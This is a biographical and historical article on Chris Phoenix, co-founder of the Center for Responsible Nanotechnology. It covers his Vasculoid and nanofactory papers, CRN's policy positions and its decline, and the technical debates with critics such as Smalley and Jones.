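# Chris Phoenix: from Stanford computer science to the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology

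## Education, software work and the route into nanotechnology, to 2002

Chris Phoenix is an American software engineer and writer on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. In December 2002 he and Mike Treder founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), and he became its director of research. According to his speaker biography for the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference*, he is best known for "Design of a Primitive Nanofactory", a paper on a self-contained factory that would build products from molecules, and for an outline of thirty studies he considered essential to the subject.

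Phoenix came to nanotechnology from outside the field. His degrees were in computing and the study of the mind rather than chemistry or physics, and he worked first on embedded software and then on dyslexia. None of the published profiles lists a research post in nanotechnology before CRN. He followed the field as an amateur for more than a decade, when it had few professionals.

### Molecular manufacturing

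Phoenix took up molecular manufacturing, an idea from the American engineer Eric Drexler. In this proposal, computer-controlled machines would build products by placing molecules precisely. Writers also call it molecular nanotechnology (MNT) and, more recently, atomically precise manufacturing (APM).

In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide at random, and the chemist relies on their shapes and reactivities to get the right product. In Drexler's scheme, a machine would hold a small reactive fragment and bring it to the workpiece at a chosen spot and angle, so that a bond formed only there. Making chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting molecules is called mechanosynthesis. Enough repetitions would yield a part with every atom in its intended place. *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, a history by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that Drexler helped to found, points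 to one advantage over a conventional robot factory: the smallest parts are atoms, which come ready-made and identical.

Drexler first proposed a route to molecular manufacturing in a 1981 paper, which suggested redesigning proteins to position molecules. Living cells contain molecular machines that build things, and he took this as proof that such machines are possible. His popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described "assemblers", microscopic robots that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He later dropped the idea of using swarms of assemblers in favour of a desktop machine about the size of a microwave oven, partly because analysis showed that swarms would be inefficient for manufacturing.

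Most of what companies sell as nanotechnology consists of particles, coatings and films whose useful properties come from their very fine structure, such as the tiny mineral particles in some sunscreens. Manufacturers make these in bulk, whereas a molecular factory would control where each molecule goes. After 2000, United States federal funding went largely to materials and nanoscale devices rather than to molecular factories. Nobody has built a general-purpose molecular factory. Between 2001 and 2003, the chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued that assemblers were physically impossible, but Drexler disputed this.

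### Drexler's class at Stanford

According to the news site Nanotechnology Now (2001), Phoenix became interested in nanotechnology in 1988, when he took Drexler's class "Nanotechnology and Exploratory Engineering" at Stanford University. Drexler was then a visiting scholar there.

Exploratory engineering is Drexler's name for designing things that nobody can yet make, to learn what a later technology could do. LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering* (2010) contrasts it with standard engineering, where a design leads to a product rather than to an understanding of what future manufacturing could produce. Drexler gives the example of the rocket in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009). Early in the twentieth century, physicists understood rocket propulsion well, but engineers lacked the metalworking and the expertise to build large aerospace vehicles. A careful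 designer could therefore have worked out a good deal about spaceflight decades before anyone could attempt it.

Martin Rinard, a graduate student in computer science, took the class that spring and reviewed it in *Drexler's Engines of Creation Probes Consequences of Design at the Nano Level* for CDA News, a newsletter on computer-aided molecular design. He does not mention Phoenix, but his review is the best account of what Phoenix would have heard. The students began with a mechanical computer, in which rods one molecule wide slide through tunnels in a solid block and knobs on the rods perform the logic. Each operation would take several picoseconds (trillionths of a second), compared with fractions of a nanosecond for the fastest production circuits of the day. Drexler believed that an electrical version might well be much faster, but he chose the mechanical one because he could analyse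 it with molecular mechanics, a fairly tractable way of modelling molecules as physical objects.

Drexler wanted a firm lower bound on performance, so he picked designs that were easy to analyse and gave them wide margins for error. He took the same approach to bearings, gears, an electric motor and a robot arm for positioning atoms. Rinard accepted that if the models were roughly right, the machines would work once built.

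Drexler proposed a chain of assemblers, each building a more capable successor, with the first perhaps made of protein. Rinard found this plausible but "so sketchy" that he could not tell whether anyone would manage it in the foreseeable future. He thought Drexler's idea of cell repair machines that would reverse ageing was farfetched. Bruce Gelin, the newsletter's publisher, complained in a review alongside Rinard's that *Engines of Creation* contained almost no chemical reasoning.

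The last part of the course dealt with social effects, including one lecture on small, smart machines that could kill people selectively and on a worldwide "living shield" of defensive devices. Rinard thought this was pure speculation, but argued that every science and engineering curriculum should have room for such a course. Phoenix's later career covered the same two subjects, machine design and the social consequences of the machines. Twenty years later, he told an anecdote about the class on the podcast The Future And You (2008).

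### Degrees, software and dyslexia

Phoenix earned a bachelor's degree in Symbolic Systems and a master's in Computer Science, both at Stanford. Faculty from philosophy, linguistics, computer science and psychology set up the Symbolic Systems major in 1985 for the joint study of mind, language, computation and logic. According to the Symbolic Systems Program's *History of the program*, "Cognitive Science" would have been the obvious name.

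Almost everything in print about these years seems to come from Phoenix himself. Nanotechnology Now later ran an author's biography that repeats its 2001 profile nearly word for word, and the podcast's notes and the conference biography share a sentence about his having worked in "advanced nanotechnology for over 15 years". The shared wording suggests that Phoenix or his organisation supplied the text, so the four profiles amount to roughly one source. No independent confirmation of either degree has turned up, though nothing contradicts them and there is no particular reason to doubt them.

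The profiles also differ on when Phoenix earned his degrees. Nanotechnology Now dates the master's degree to 1991, while the Future of Humanity Institute dates both degrees to that year, which is possible because Stanford lets students pursue the two together. The fifteen years are less plausible. Counted back from 2008, they begin in 1993 at the latest, when Phoenix had a full-time job in another industry. The conference biography itself says he had studied and written about molecular manufacturing only "since 2000". Most likely, he followed the field from 1988, was contributing ideas by 1996, and made it a main occupation around 2000.

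From 1991 to 1997, Phoenix wrote embedded software, the code that runs inside a device and operates it, at Electronics for Imaging, a California company that makes controllers for colour printers. His software background showed in a 2001 interview with Nanotechnology Now. Asked where progress was coming from, he said everywhere except, probably, the software to design and run products with 10^20 moving parts. He wanted people to start writing that software at once, before the hardware existed.

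In 1997 he left the software industry for what the profiles call dyslexia correction and for research on perceptual changes in dyslexia. The profiles name no method, employer or publication. A "cure for dyslexia" was among the topics of his second 2008 appearance on The Future And You, but the episode's description cites no study. At the end of 2001 he was dividing his time between his dyslexia research, several inventions and writing about nanotechnology.

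### Entering the field without a post

A small, open community made an amateur's career in nanotechnology possible. Its centre was the Foresight Institute, which Drexler and Christine Peterson founded in 1986 to promote nanotechnology and prepare for its effects. The institute's first conference, in October 1989, drew about 150 people. Foresight's own history describes it as a research meeting for specialists in areas such as protein design and the imaging of atoms, but MIT Technology Review reported that more than half the talks covered policy, computation theory, the consequences of nanotechnology for society, and Drexler's assemblers. That mix suited someone with a computing degree and an interest in policy. The first two technical conferences were by invitation only, but in 1992 Foresight held a general one for entrepreneurs, policymakers, students and investors. Nanotechnology Now says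 Phoenix attended "numerous" nanotechnology conferences but does not list them.

Between conferences, the discussion continued by mailing list and on sci.nanotech, a newsgroup on Usenet, the network of public discussion boards that predates the web. J. Storrs Hall, a writer on molecular nanotechnology, founded the group and moderated it for ten years, according to Chemeurope's entry *J. Storrs Hall*. The group also carried news of the movement. One archived post reproduces the October newsletter of the Foresight Institute (1988), with items on hypertext publishing, technical advances and a nanotechnology course at another university. By 2001 Phoenix was a co-moderator. The work was unpaid, as far as anyone has reported, but it carried some standing among people who argued about the subject every week, because moderators decided which messages appeared.

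He also helped to review "a major book and a Ph.D. thesis on nanotech", but the profiles identify neither. Drexler's 1991 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the first doctorate on the subject, is an obvious candidate for the thesis. The book could equally be *Nanosystems* (1992), the technical book that grew out of Drexler's thesis and the Stanford course, or *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999), a study of medical uses by Robert Freitas, with whom Phoenix was by then collaborating.

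Phoenix was a Senior Associate of the Foresight Institute, a grade of membership rather than a staff position. Senior Associates committed to supporting the institute for five years and in return could attend small annual gatherings. These were usually closed to everyone else, according to a notice in the Foresight Institute's *nanodot administrivia*. The title is evidence of his commitment and his access to influential people in the field, but not of scientific standing.

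### The Vasculoid

In June 1996 Phoenix proposed "roboblood", a machine to replace human blood, and the idea set off a long discussion on sci.nanotech and elsewhere. Freitas then worked on it with him, on and off, for six years. *A Personal Nanomedical Appliance to Replace Human Blood* (Freitas and Phoenix, 2002) was Phoenix's first substantial technical publication, and it names the device the Vasculoid. Announcing the paper on Foresight's website, Phoenix (2002) called the device "rather aggressive", said the paper had 587 references and credited the medical information to Freitas.

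Freitas and Phoenix's argument starts from how little of the blood is essential. An adult man has about 5,400 cubic centimetres of blood. They calculated that, at peak demand, it carries at most about 125 cubic centimetres of essential molecules and 90 of essential cells, not counting red cells, since the machine would take over carrying oxygen. The remaining 96 per cent, mostly water, serves to transport these molecules and cells, so a machine that moved them directly could do without it.

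The Vasculoid would do this with square plates of a sapphire-like material, lining every blood vessel in the body one plate deep. Each plate would be a self-contained robot about a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Flexible bumpers between the plates would keep the lining watertight and let it bend with the body. The vessels would be drained, so the heart would have nothing to pump and would stand still. Tiny moving arms on the plates, modelled on the cilia that sweep mucus along the airways, would pass containers from plate to plate, with "tankers" carrying molecules such as oxygen and glucose and larger "boxcars" carrying living cells. At its destination, a tanker would dock at a special plate and unload into the tissue.

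| Feature | Design figure |
|---|---|
| Robots in total, active and stored | about 500 trillion |
| Plates lining the vessels | about 150 trillion, covering about 300 square metres |
| Docking bays for tankers | 24 trillion, or 16 per cent of the plates |
| Locks for boxcars | 32.6 billion, each the size of 30 plates |
| Total mass | about 2 kilograms |
| Power use | about 30 watts at rest, 200 at peak exertion |

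The device would draw its power from the body's glucose and oxygen. Since a human body gives off about 100 watts at rest and 1,600 at its peak, Freitas and Phoenix concluded that the extra heat would do no harm.

They expected the machine to prevent fatal bleeding from wounds and to stop bacteria, viruses and migrating cancer cells from travelling through the vessels, because it would not carry them. They acknowledged that this selectivity would also create a problem. A natural kidney filters out all small molecules and takes back the ones the body needs, so it clears even unfamiliar poisons. The Vasculoid would carry only what it recognised, so an unfamiliar toxin that entered the tissues, through the skin for instance, would stay there unless some of the spare plates could identify it and either break it down or route it to the kidney.

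Freitas and Phoenix wrote that their paper is "not intended to represent an actual engineering design". It is a scaling study of whether the machinery would fit in the available space, work fast enough and use a tolerable amount of energy. They assumed a mature molecular manufacturing industry and many decades of experience with machines inside the body. They also conceded that medicine that advanced would probably have gentler cures for most circulatory diseases, so choosing the Vasculoid would be largely a matter of personal taste.

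This is exploratory engineering much as Drexler taught it, but less cautious. Drexler's molecular computer needed a few kinds of part and a model of how molecules move, whereas the Vasculoid needs hundreds of trillions of robots to cooperate inside a living body. Rinard had objected to the cell repair machines that nobody understood the body, or how to control such machines, well enough. That objection applies at least as strongly to the Vasculoid. Calculations can show that the idea would not fail for lack of room or power. Finding out whether tissue would tolerate the lining would take experiments, which were not possible because there was nothing to test.

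The paper appeared in April 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which was outside the medical mainstream. Mark Walker (2002) announced the paper to a mailing list of transhumanists, people who favour using technology to alter human bodies and minds, and also asked for contributions to a sister magazine, *Transhumanity*. Eight months later Phoenix and Treder founded CRN, and Phoenix began to work on nanotechnology full-time.

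## Founding and running the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology

CRN grew out of email correspondence. Around spring 2002, about when the Vasculoid paper came out, Phoenix sent Mike Treder his research on how quickly molecular manufacturing might develop. Treder replied under the subject line "Holy hell!", according to Semiconductor Digest's *Voices from the grass roots call for responsible nano policy* (2003). They founded CRN that December. Phoenix lived in Arizona and Treder in New York, and they still had not met in May 2003.

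Phoenix supplied the technical argument, while Treder had contacts and had managed technology and communications companies. James Hughes (2011), in *Big Changes Afoot for the IEET in 2012*, recalls that Treder helped draw him into transhumanism in 2001 and worked with him on the board of the World Transhumanist Association from the beginning. Transhumanists were also among the first readers of the Vasculoid paper, so the two founders probably moved in the same circles before they wrote to each other.

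In its first announcement, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (2003) said it wanted a world that used nanotechnology widely for good purposes and limited malicious uses by "effective administration". The founders expected supercomputers smaller than a grain of sand, weapons smaller than a mosquito and factories that would sit on a kitchen counter. They promised to research the political, economic, military, humanitarian and technological issues and to propose workable policies, though Phoenix called their role "primarily" educational. A month after the founding, he said they were already finding good solutions.

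Many chemists rejected the premise. George Whitesides of Harvard told Semiconductor Digest that talk of nanofactories arriving soon was "nonsense", and that the assembler might never be possible. James Von Ehr, whose company Zyvex was trying to develop molecularly precise manufacturing, thought it a decade or more away. CRN wanted the government to pay for a feasibility study, as Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute had urged Congress to do that April. The request was reasonable, since either answer would have been useful. Without waiting for a study, CRN announced in *CRN publishes list of future nanotech dangers* (2003) that it had identified eleven separate risks, including economic disruption, terrorism, black markets and unstable arms races. Phoenix stressed that the findings were preliminary.

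### What the founders meant by "responsible"

Jamais Cascio's *Revolution in a Box* (2006), an email interview for the website WorldChanging, gives the fullest explanation of the name. Cascio was a friendly interviewer and disclosed that he belonged to a CRN task force. The founders placed themselves between "resignation", meaning giving up on managing the technology, and "relinquishment", meaning giving up the technology itself. They wanted molecular manufacturing developed as fast as it safely could be, because they thought it was dangerous and that somebody would develop it anyway. In their view, the only realistic alternative to responsible development was irresponsible development.

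They gave "responsible" five parts:

- taking precautions against a new arms race;
- preventing a monopoly by one nation, bloc or corporation;
- sharing the benefits as widely as possible;
- adopting sensible global regulations to deal with effects on the environment;
- guarding against severe economic disruption and the suffering it would cause.

The urgency came from exponential manufacturing, the growth in capacity when manufacturing systems make more manufacturing systems. The founders told Cascio that someone with one nanofactory could build thousands more in a day or less, at very low cost. They expected that a medium-sized nation with sole control of the technology would become a superpower, and that rivals would foresee this, so they feared pre-emptive strikes and an arms race less stable than the nuclear one.

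The first two aims on their list conflict, because several powers with the technology may race each other, while a single power with it would have a monopoly. CRN proposed a single international development programme, which Treder defended by arguing that the whole world would share the risks. This would address both concerns in principle, but rival governments would have to pool the most powerful military technology they could imagine before any of them knew whether it worked.

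CRN's founders also distinguished two forms of the precautionary principle, the rule that uncertainty about a danger is no excuse for ignoring it. They rejected the strict form, which forbids any action that might pose a risk, because it leaves no room to consider the risks of doing nothing, such as the deaths that a delayed medical technology might have prevented. CRN accepted the active form, which requires people to choose the least risky feasible alternative and to take responsibility for what follows.

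Within weeks of the first announcement, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology responded to the ETC Group, a watchdog organisation that had called for an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. *Shutdown of nanotech irresponsible and dangerous, says CRN* (2003) argued against a halt to all nanotechnology research and development, a much broader measure than the one ETC had proposed.

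### Two volunteers and a charity

CRN gave New York as its headquarters, but its founders ran it as a virtual organisation from their homes. It was an affiliate of World Care, a charity that collects surplus goods for relief work and had no evident connection with nanotechnology. The affiliation presumably let CRN receive donations under World Care's tax status. The founders told Cascio that CRN had no paid positions and that they had given their time "in lieu of professional paying careers". In November 2007, CRN described itself on its homepage as completely dependent on small grants and individual contributions.

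The Foresight Institute's *Moving closer to real molecular manufacturing* reports that CRN did research under a grant from NASA's Institute for Advanced Concepts, which supported speculative ideas, and that Phoenix used the results in a long study of how to develop the technology.

In June 2003 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (2003) named its first six advisers. One was Drexler, whose class had introduced Phoenix to nanotechnology. The others were Lisa Hopper, the founder of World Care; José Cordeiro, an engineer and economist in Venezuela; Jerome Glenn, who directed the Millennium Project, a programme of global futures research; Douglas Mulhall, an environmentalist; and Rosa Wang, a financial adviser to non-profits. None of the six was a laboratory chemist, although chemists were the people CRN most needed to persuade. Treder said he wanted to add experts in economics, philosophy,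 sociology, ecology and politics.

Treder was president at first and soon afterwards executive director. He made most of the public statements, recruited supporters and travelled. ScienceBlog's *Nanotechnology's Radical Future* reports on his three-week tour of Australia and New Zealand, where he spoke in twelve cities. Phoenix wrote the technical papers and appeared before expert bodies. The two often answered interviewers jointly as "CRN", so readers can rarely tell whose view an answer expresses. In the Cascio interview they use "we" except for a single "I", in a remark that nobody can count on those in power not being "insanely stupid".

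The Foresight Institute's *Best of 2003 awards from Nanotechnology Now* (2004) records that the news site gave CRN its "Best of the Best" and "Best Advocate" awards. But Nanotechnology Now also reprinted CRN's press releases, and its editor, Rocky Rawstern, later joined one of CRN's working groups. The awards are better evidence of CRN's standing among people who already took molecular manufacturing seriously than of its wider influence.

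### Phoenix as director of research

On 11 December 2003, a year after the founding, Phoenix appeared in Washington before the Science Advisory Board of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which was assessing the possible environmental effects of nanotechnology. Treder wrote in *CRN makes presentation to EPA* that the agency had invited Phoenix to join a panel with other experts. CRN put an expanded version of his material on its website. Cascio later called this "a major presentation", which overstates one place on a panel, but the invitation was still notable for an organisation with two volunteers and no laboratory.

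In January 2004 the founders began a daily weblog on their research and on technical and political news. In Howard's *Blogging responsibly* (2005), a guest slot on the NanoBot blog, they said they hoped to draw attention to the technology's "real risks and benefits". In 2007 Phoenix reported live from the conference on the roadmap for molecular manufacturing that the Foresight Institute and the research organisation Battelle had sponsored.

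CRN also made its case to a committee of the National Academy of Sciences in February 2005. On a web page connected with that presentation, CRN considered a device that performed 10 million operations a second, about ten times the rate of the fastest known enzymes. Over a range of 100 nanometres, a part would need to move at only about 2 metres a second. CRN then argued that a much slower system, one that took 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) to produce its own weight, would still be well worth having, because an inkjet printer takes about that long to print its own weight in ink. The comparison does not address whether the operations would work reliably.

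Phoenix joined the scientific advisory board of Nanorex, which made software for designing molecular machines. He had complained in 2001 that such software was lagging behind. In 2008 both founders spoke at the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference. Phoenix was living in Miami by then, according to his Future of Humanity Institute biography.

### Thirty Essential Studies

Phoenix's outline "Thirty Essential Nanotechnology Studies" set out the research that CRN wanted governments and other institutions to take up. CRN argued that nobody had come close to studying molecular manufacturing adequately. MERLOT's *Nanotechnology*, an entry in a catalogue of teaching materials, lists the five groups of studies: fundamental theory, possible technological capabilities, bootstrapping potential, product capabilities and policy questions. Each group builds on the ones before it. For example, working out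 which laws a nanofactory would call for requires knowing what it could make, which depends on whether the chemistry works.

CRN attached preliminary conclusions to the outline. The founders discussed many of the same topics in their replies to Cascio, which give a good idea of what they expected the studies to find.

Bootstrapping is the problem of getting from existing tools to the first nanofactory, and from that to a useful one. The founders expected scientists to build the first, tiny nanofactory by intricate laboratory methods. It would build a larger one, which would build a larger one still, and so on many times over. They inferred that even the earliest usable nanofactory would have to work extremely fast, since a slow machine could never get through so many generations. They thought any nation able to support a space programme could also do substantial research towards molecular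 manufacturing.

They expected early nanofactories to make laptops, phones, cars and home appliances, with medicines and food coming later. Organic molecules are so varied that making them would take a very large number of different reactions. Food also contains water, whose small molecules would drift about and "gum up the factory".

Cascio objected that spaceflight and planetary engineering are hard because of design, power and scale, and that better manufacturing would not remove these difficulties. The founders replied that engineers spend much of their time compensating for slow and expensive prototypes. They compared a computer chip whose circuits are fixed in the factory, which a team must work on for months to eliminate every mistake, with one that can be reconfigured in seconds, for which one person can finish a design in a week or two. They argued that nanofactories would make most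 hardware like the second chip. They conceded that this was less true where safety was critical, which is a large exception because it covers aircraft, crewed spacecraft and anything placed inside a human body.

They singled out the policy question of whether the law would let people develop and share nanofactory designs freely, as open-source programmers share code. They thought governments could easily outlaw unrestricted manufacturing but would find it far harder to prevent.

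CRN urged institutions to run the thirty studies in parallel rather than starting with the theory, even though the studies depended on one another. Its preliminary conclusions pointed to a crisis, and if nanofactories might arrive within a decade, a programme that settled the chemistry before it turned to policy could finish too late. But in a parallel programme, some studies would have to assume answers that others had not yet produced. If mechanosynthesis turned out to be a poor basis for manufacturing, much of the policy work would no longer apply. Whether the parallel approach was worth this risk depended almost entirely on CRN's forecast of when the technology would arrive.

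### The task force

In 2005 the Foresight Institute and Battelle announced their technology roadmap, a plan of the technical steps towards molecular manufacturing. CRN expected the project to speed up development and wanted policy work to keep pace. *New Task Force to Study Nanotech Implications* (Treder, 2005) announced a task force in response on 16 August. The charter members were the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute; the writer David Brin; Jerome Glenn; and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The Society of Manufacturing Engineers and the Society of Police Futurists International joined as organisations. By March 2006 the task force had more than sixty members on five continents.

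CRN had planned to use the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions in rounds and revise their answers after seeing each other's. But for their first project, the members chose to write independent essays on what worried them most. The first eleven appeared in March 2006 in *Nanotechnology Perceptions*, a peer-reviewed journal published in Basel, and CRN's release *New nanotechnology analysis* (2006) lists them. Phoenix wrote "The Need For Limits". Freitas, his co-author on the Vasculoid, asked whether molecular manufacturing was "Too Dangerous to Allow", and Treder wrote on weapons. Other essays covered policing, human enhancement, artificial intelligence and an open-source economy. A second collection was to follow in the next issue.

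The discussions with members of the task force persuaded CRN's founders that it would be irresponsible not to study the deliberate release of tiny self-copying robots. CRN had generally played down the fear of such robots escaping by accident. In an interview that month with Rawstern, the Nanotechnology Now editor, the founders still dismissed Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, in which such robots run wild, as silly. They continued to regard war as the greatest and least understood danger.

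Later a working group of thirty, including Phoenix, Treder and Cascio, wrote a series of scenarios for how molecular manufacturing might emerge. Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology Tomorrows* explains that a policy that looks sound in one scenario may be dangerous in another, so planners should look for policies that work in several. The scenarios were more modest than the comprehensive recommendations Treder had promised in 2005, which do not seem to have appeared.

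### How CRN ended

In February 2008, Treder reviewed the organisation's record in *CRN at Five Years Old*. He believed CRN and its allies had apparently won the argument over whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, though he named no sceptic who had changed sides. He was less sure of CRN's case for top-down regulation, and accepted that looser, networked solutions might work better.

He also moved the forecast back by about five years. CRN had originally said that the technology might arrive by 2010, likely would by 2015 and almost certainly would by 2020. The new dates were 2010 to 2015, 2015 to 2020 and 2020 to 2025. Treder acknowledged that without the urgency, people might regard CRN's other positions as "only of academic interest". All these dates have now passed, and nobody has built a nanofactory.

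The review ended by looking ahead to the next five years, but CRN did not continue in its old form for that long. Hughes persuaded Treder to become full-time managing director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist think tank where Treder was already a fellow. The move came at about the end of 2008, judging by the three years in the post that Hughes credited to Treder when he stepped down in December 2011. CRN lost one of its two leaders, the one who had handled publicity and recruitment.

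No dated statement of CRN's closure has turned up. In November 2007 the footer of its homepage gave its affiliation with World Care in the present tense, and a later version uses the past tense. CRN most likely lapsed gradually after Treder left, as a volunteer organisation with no staff or office can.

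## The nanofactory papers and the case for restricted manufacturing

CRN's warnings depended on Phoenix's own technical claim that factories would be turning out finished goods soon after somebody built the first working fabricator, a nanoscale machine that builds one small block by mechanosynthesis. He argued for it in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003), which CRN publicised. Treder's announcement, *Nanofactory Design Study Prompts Concern*, called the 84-page paper the most comprehensive study of nanofactory architecture so far. Phoenix assumed that a fabricator existed, rather than designing one, and asked what it would take to get from there to a tabletop factory.

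A single fabricator would be too slow to make anything large enough to see. Phoenix calculated that even at a million atoms a second, it would need more than a billion years to build a gram. A factory therefore needs an enormous number of fabricators working at once, and a way to combine their output.

### From one fabricator to a tabletop factory

In Phoenix's design, each fabricator makes a cube 200 nanometres wide, which he called a nanoblock. It holds up to 1.4 billion atoms, enough for a simple computer processor or a set of tiny motors. Small cranes press eight nanoblocks together into a cube twice as wide, larger cranes join eight of those cubes, and so on up. This repeated joining is convergent assembly. Nineteen doublings bring the product to the size of a large grapefruit:

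200 nanometres × 2^19 = 200 nanometres × 524,288 ≈ 10.5 centimetres

Each doubling combines eight cubes into one, so the finished cube contains 8^19 nanoblocks, about 144 quadrillion, and the factory needs a working fabricator for each. If the cube were solid diamond, it would weigh about 4 kilograms.

Rows of ridges on the blocks' faces join them without glue or bolts. When two faces meet, the ridges interlock and spread, and a thin wedge slips into the gap and locks them. Products could leave the factory folded and open out afterwards, so a factory could make things larger than itself.

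Phoenix expected the joining to take very little time, so the factory's production time is roughly the time one fabricator takes to make one nanoblock. He estimated this at about three hours, for an output of about 4 kilograms in that time. The figure derives from a hypothetical assembler by Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who works on nanotechnology. Merkle had calculated 28 hours for a billion atoms, using a signalling method that held the machine to a tenth of its possible speed. Phoenix replaced that method to reach his estimate, which he called "plausible, though not defensible".

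Background radiation would keep breaking the machinery. Using an estimate of Drexler's, Phoenix gave each fabricator a 0.024 per cent chance of failing in a year. The factory would have so many fabricators that about ten billion would fail in every three-hour cycle. He therefore arranged them in squares of nine, of which only eight have to work. A square fails only if two of its fabricators do. There are 36 possible pairs, so the yearly chance is about 36 × 0.00024², or two in a million. Nine squares then form a larger group with one spare square, and the same calculation gives that group a failure rate of less than two in ten billion. Three such layers would bring the risk for the whole factory below 3 in 10,000 a year. Phoenix used four, which required about 60 per cent more fabricators than a factory without spares. This calculation depends on radiation doing its damage at scattered points.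 Phoenix acknowledged that if one particle could wreck several neighbouring fabricators, the spares would have to be further apart.

Heat is the other large problem. Phoenix estimated the energy lost to friction, chemistry and computing, rounded up generously, and got 140 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of product. At 4 kilograms in three hours, the factory would draw nearly 200 kilowatts, enough for well over a hundred homes, inside a box of half a cubic metre. He proposed to pump just under two litres of fluid a second through channels between the fabricators. The fluid would carry tiny capsules of ice, which would absorb heat as they melted and hold the factory at 0 °C. It would also deliver the feedstock, the small molecules from which the fabricators build.

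The factory would weigh a little under 10 kilograms without its coolant, so it would need two or three cycles to make its own weight in parts. Phoenix added another cycle to replace blocks that radiation had damaged, for a total of three or four cycles, or nine to twelve hours. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, gave the minimum copying time as twelve hours, though Phoenix gave fifteen in his overview.

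The first full-sized factory would take longer. Starting from one fabricator, engineers would build about sixty devices, each with twice the capacity of the one before. Phoenix counted 250 to 300 cycles, or about 40 days, if every design worked the first time. He did not try to estimate how long debugging would take.

### The argument from speed

Phoenix told Rawstern (2003), in *All About Bootstrapping*, that he had written the paper to show that molecular manufacturing "will be a really big deal, and could happen quite suddenly". His argument has four steps:

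1. Somebody can build a fabricator, and the rewards are so great that somebody will.
2. A nanofactory follows within months, because the rest is mechanical engineering that people can design and simulate in advance.
3. A nanofactory can make another nanofactory, so capacity grows exponentially.
4. Capacity therefore grows faster than governments can respond, and they need a policy before the first fabricator works.

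Years later, Phoenix gave the simplest illustration of the third step in *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), notes by GiveWell, a charity evaluator that was looking into the risks. If each factory can copy itself in a day, one factory becomes 2 after one day, 1,024 after ten, 1,048,576 after twenty and 1,073,741,824 after thirty.

Taken literally, that month of doubling is impossible on Phoenix's own numbers. He allowed 250 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, including cooling. At 8 kilograms each, building the last day's half a billion factories would take about a trillion kilowatt-hours, some twenty times what the world's power stations generated in a day in 2003. Phoenix knew that power would run short and expected the factories to make solar collectors as well. The power supply would then have to double along with the factories, a weak point that an engineer criticized.

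### Whether anyone can build a fabricator

The chemist Richard Smalley made the best-known objection to the first step. He argued that no robot arm could steer all the atoms in a chemical reaction along the right path, because there are many of them and each can move in several directions. He said the "fingers" needed to control them would be too fat to fit in the space and so sticky that they couldn't release the atoms they held.

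Although he was a sceptic himself, the British physicist Richard Jones answered Smalley in 2004 on his blog, Soft Machines. He pointed out that nothing steers the atoms in a chemist's flask either. Reacting molecules move from one low-energy arrangement to the next by the route with the lowest energy barrier, because the other barriers are too high. If Smalley's argument were sound, Jones wrote, ordinary chemistry would be impossible too. Fixing one of the molecules to a surface should make the reaction easier, since it leaves fewer ways for the atoms to move.

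Jones also cited an experiment in which researchers used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that can image and push single atoms, to bring two molecules together and bond them. They worked at 20 degrees above absolute zero and had to inject electrons to trigger the reaction. Phoenix cited the same work in his nanofactory paper and conceded that such demonstrations had "not yet approached the capability of building complex parts". The experiment counts against Smalley's claim of impossibility, but it falls far short of a machine that places a billion atoms unattended.

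Jones's own doubts were about physics. In his book, also called *Soft Machines*, he argued that constant thermal jostling and strong surface forces make scaled-down rigid machinery a poor fit for the nanoscale, and that engineers would do better to copy the soft, flexible machines in living cells. Phoenix had tried to design around both effects. In his design, pins hold the moving parts in place despite thermal vibration, and the ridges have narrow tops so that the blocks have less surface to stick together.

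Phoenix and Jones also argued directly. Phoenix asked why evolution had never produced graphite, a very strong material that chemists can make in small sheets by wet chemistry. He argued that if evolution missed something so useful, biology is hardly proof of what works best. Jones replied in *If biology is so smart, how come it never invented the mobile phone...* that evolution had worked on nanoscale machines first and longest, so its solutions there are probably close to the best available. He added that small organisms need toughness and the ability to heal more than strength, and that because a material's strength depends on its defects, the hard part is making large amounts of graphite without any. Phoenix could answer that mechanosynthesis in a nanofactory would leave almost no defects, but nobody had shown that it would.

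CRN presented its case to the National Research Council for *A Matter of Size* (2006), the council's review of the US federal nanotechnology programme. The council did not rule out molecular manufacturing, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict which reactions such systems could carry out, or their error rates, speed or efficiency. It favoured funding experiments that could connect with the theory. This conclusion weakens Phoenix's case because his calculations depend on those unknowns. The three hours come from an assumed speed, the squares of nine from an assumed failure rate, and the 200 kilowatts from an assumed efficiency. Phoenix himself had warned that readers should view any numerical results "with suspicion".

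*Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (Umbrello and Baum, 2018) still described the technology as something that did not exist and might not be feasible.

### How fast factories could multiply

In September 2004 an engineer blogging as selenite0 granted that the basic design could probably work. But he argued that the factory would need a lot of support equipment and could not copy itself as fast as Phoenix claimed, even if it plugged into the existing grid.

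Phoenix replied that it would not, because it would need its own power source and a large plant to chill and recirculate the fluid. He admitted that he had not calculated the plant's mass. His reply rather strengthened the objection. The engineer answered that a nanofactory is useless without its power supply and cooling plant, so a copy has to include them, and that building the factory itself would probably take only a small fraction of the total time.

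They also disagreed about reliability. Phoenix thought that mechanical breakdowns would be either "vanishingly unlikely" or the result of design faults that engineers could find and fix. The engineer expected dirt in the feedstock, leaking molecules and broken fragments, and said that a reliable system has to cope with errors after they happen. He also did not believe that engineers could perfect the factory by simulation before the first fabricator existed, since simulations leave out whatever nobody has thought of. Experience with new machinery supports the engineer's view. Phoenix had planned carefully for radiation, whose effects he could calculate, but much less carefully for contamination.

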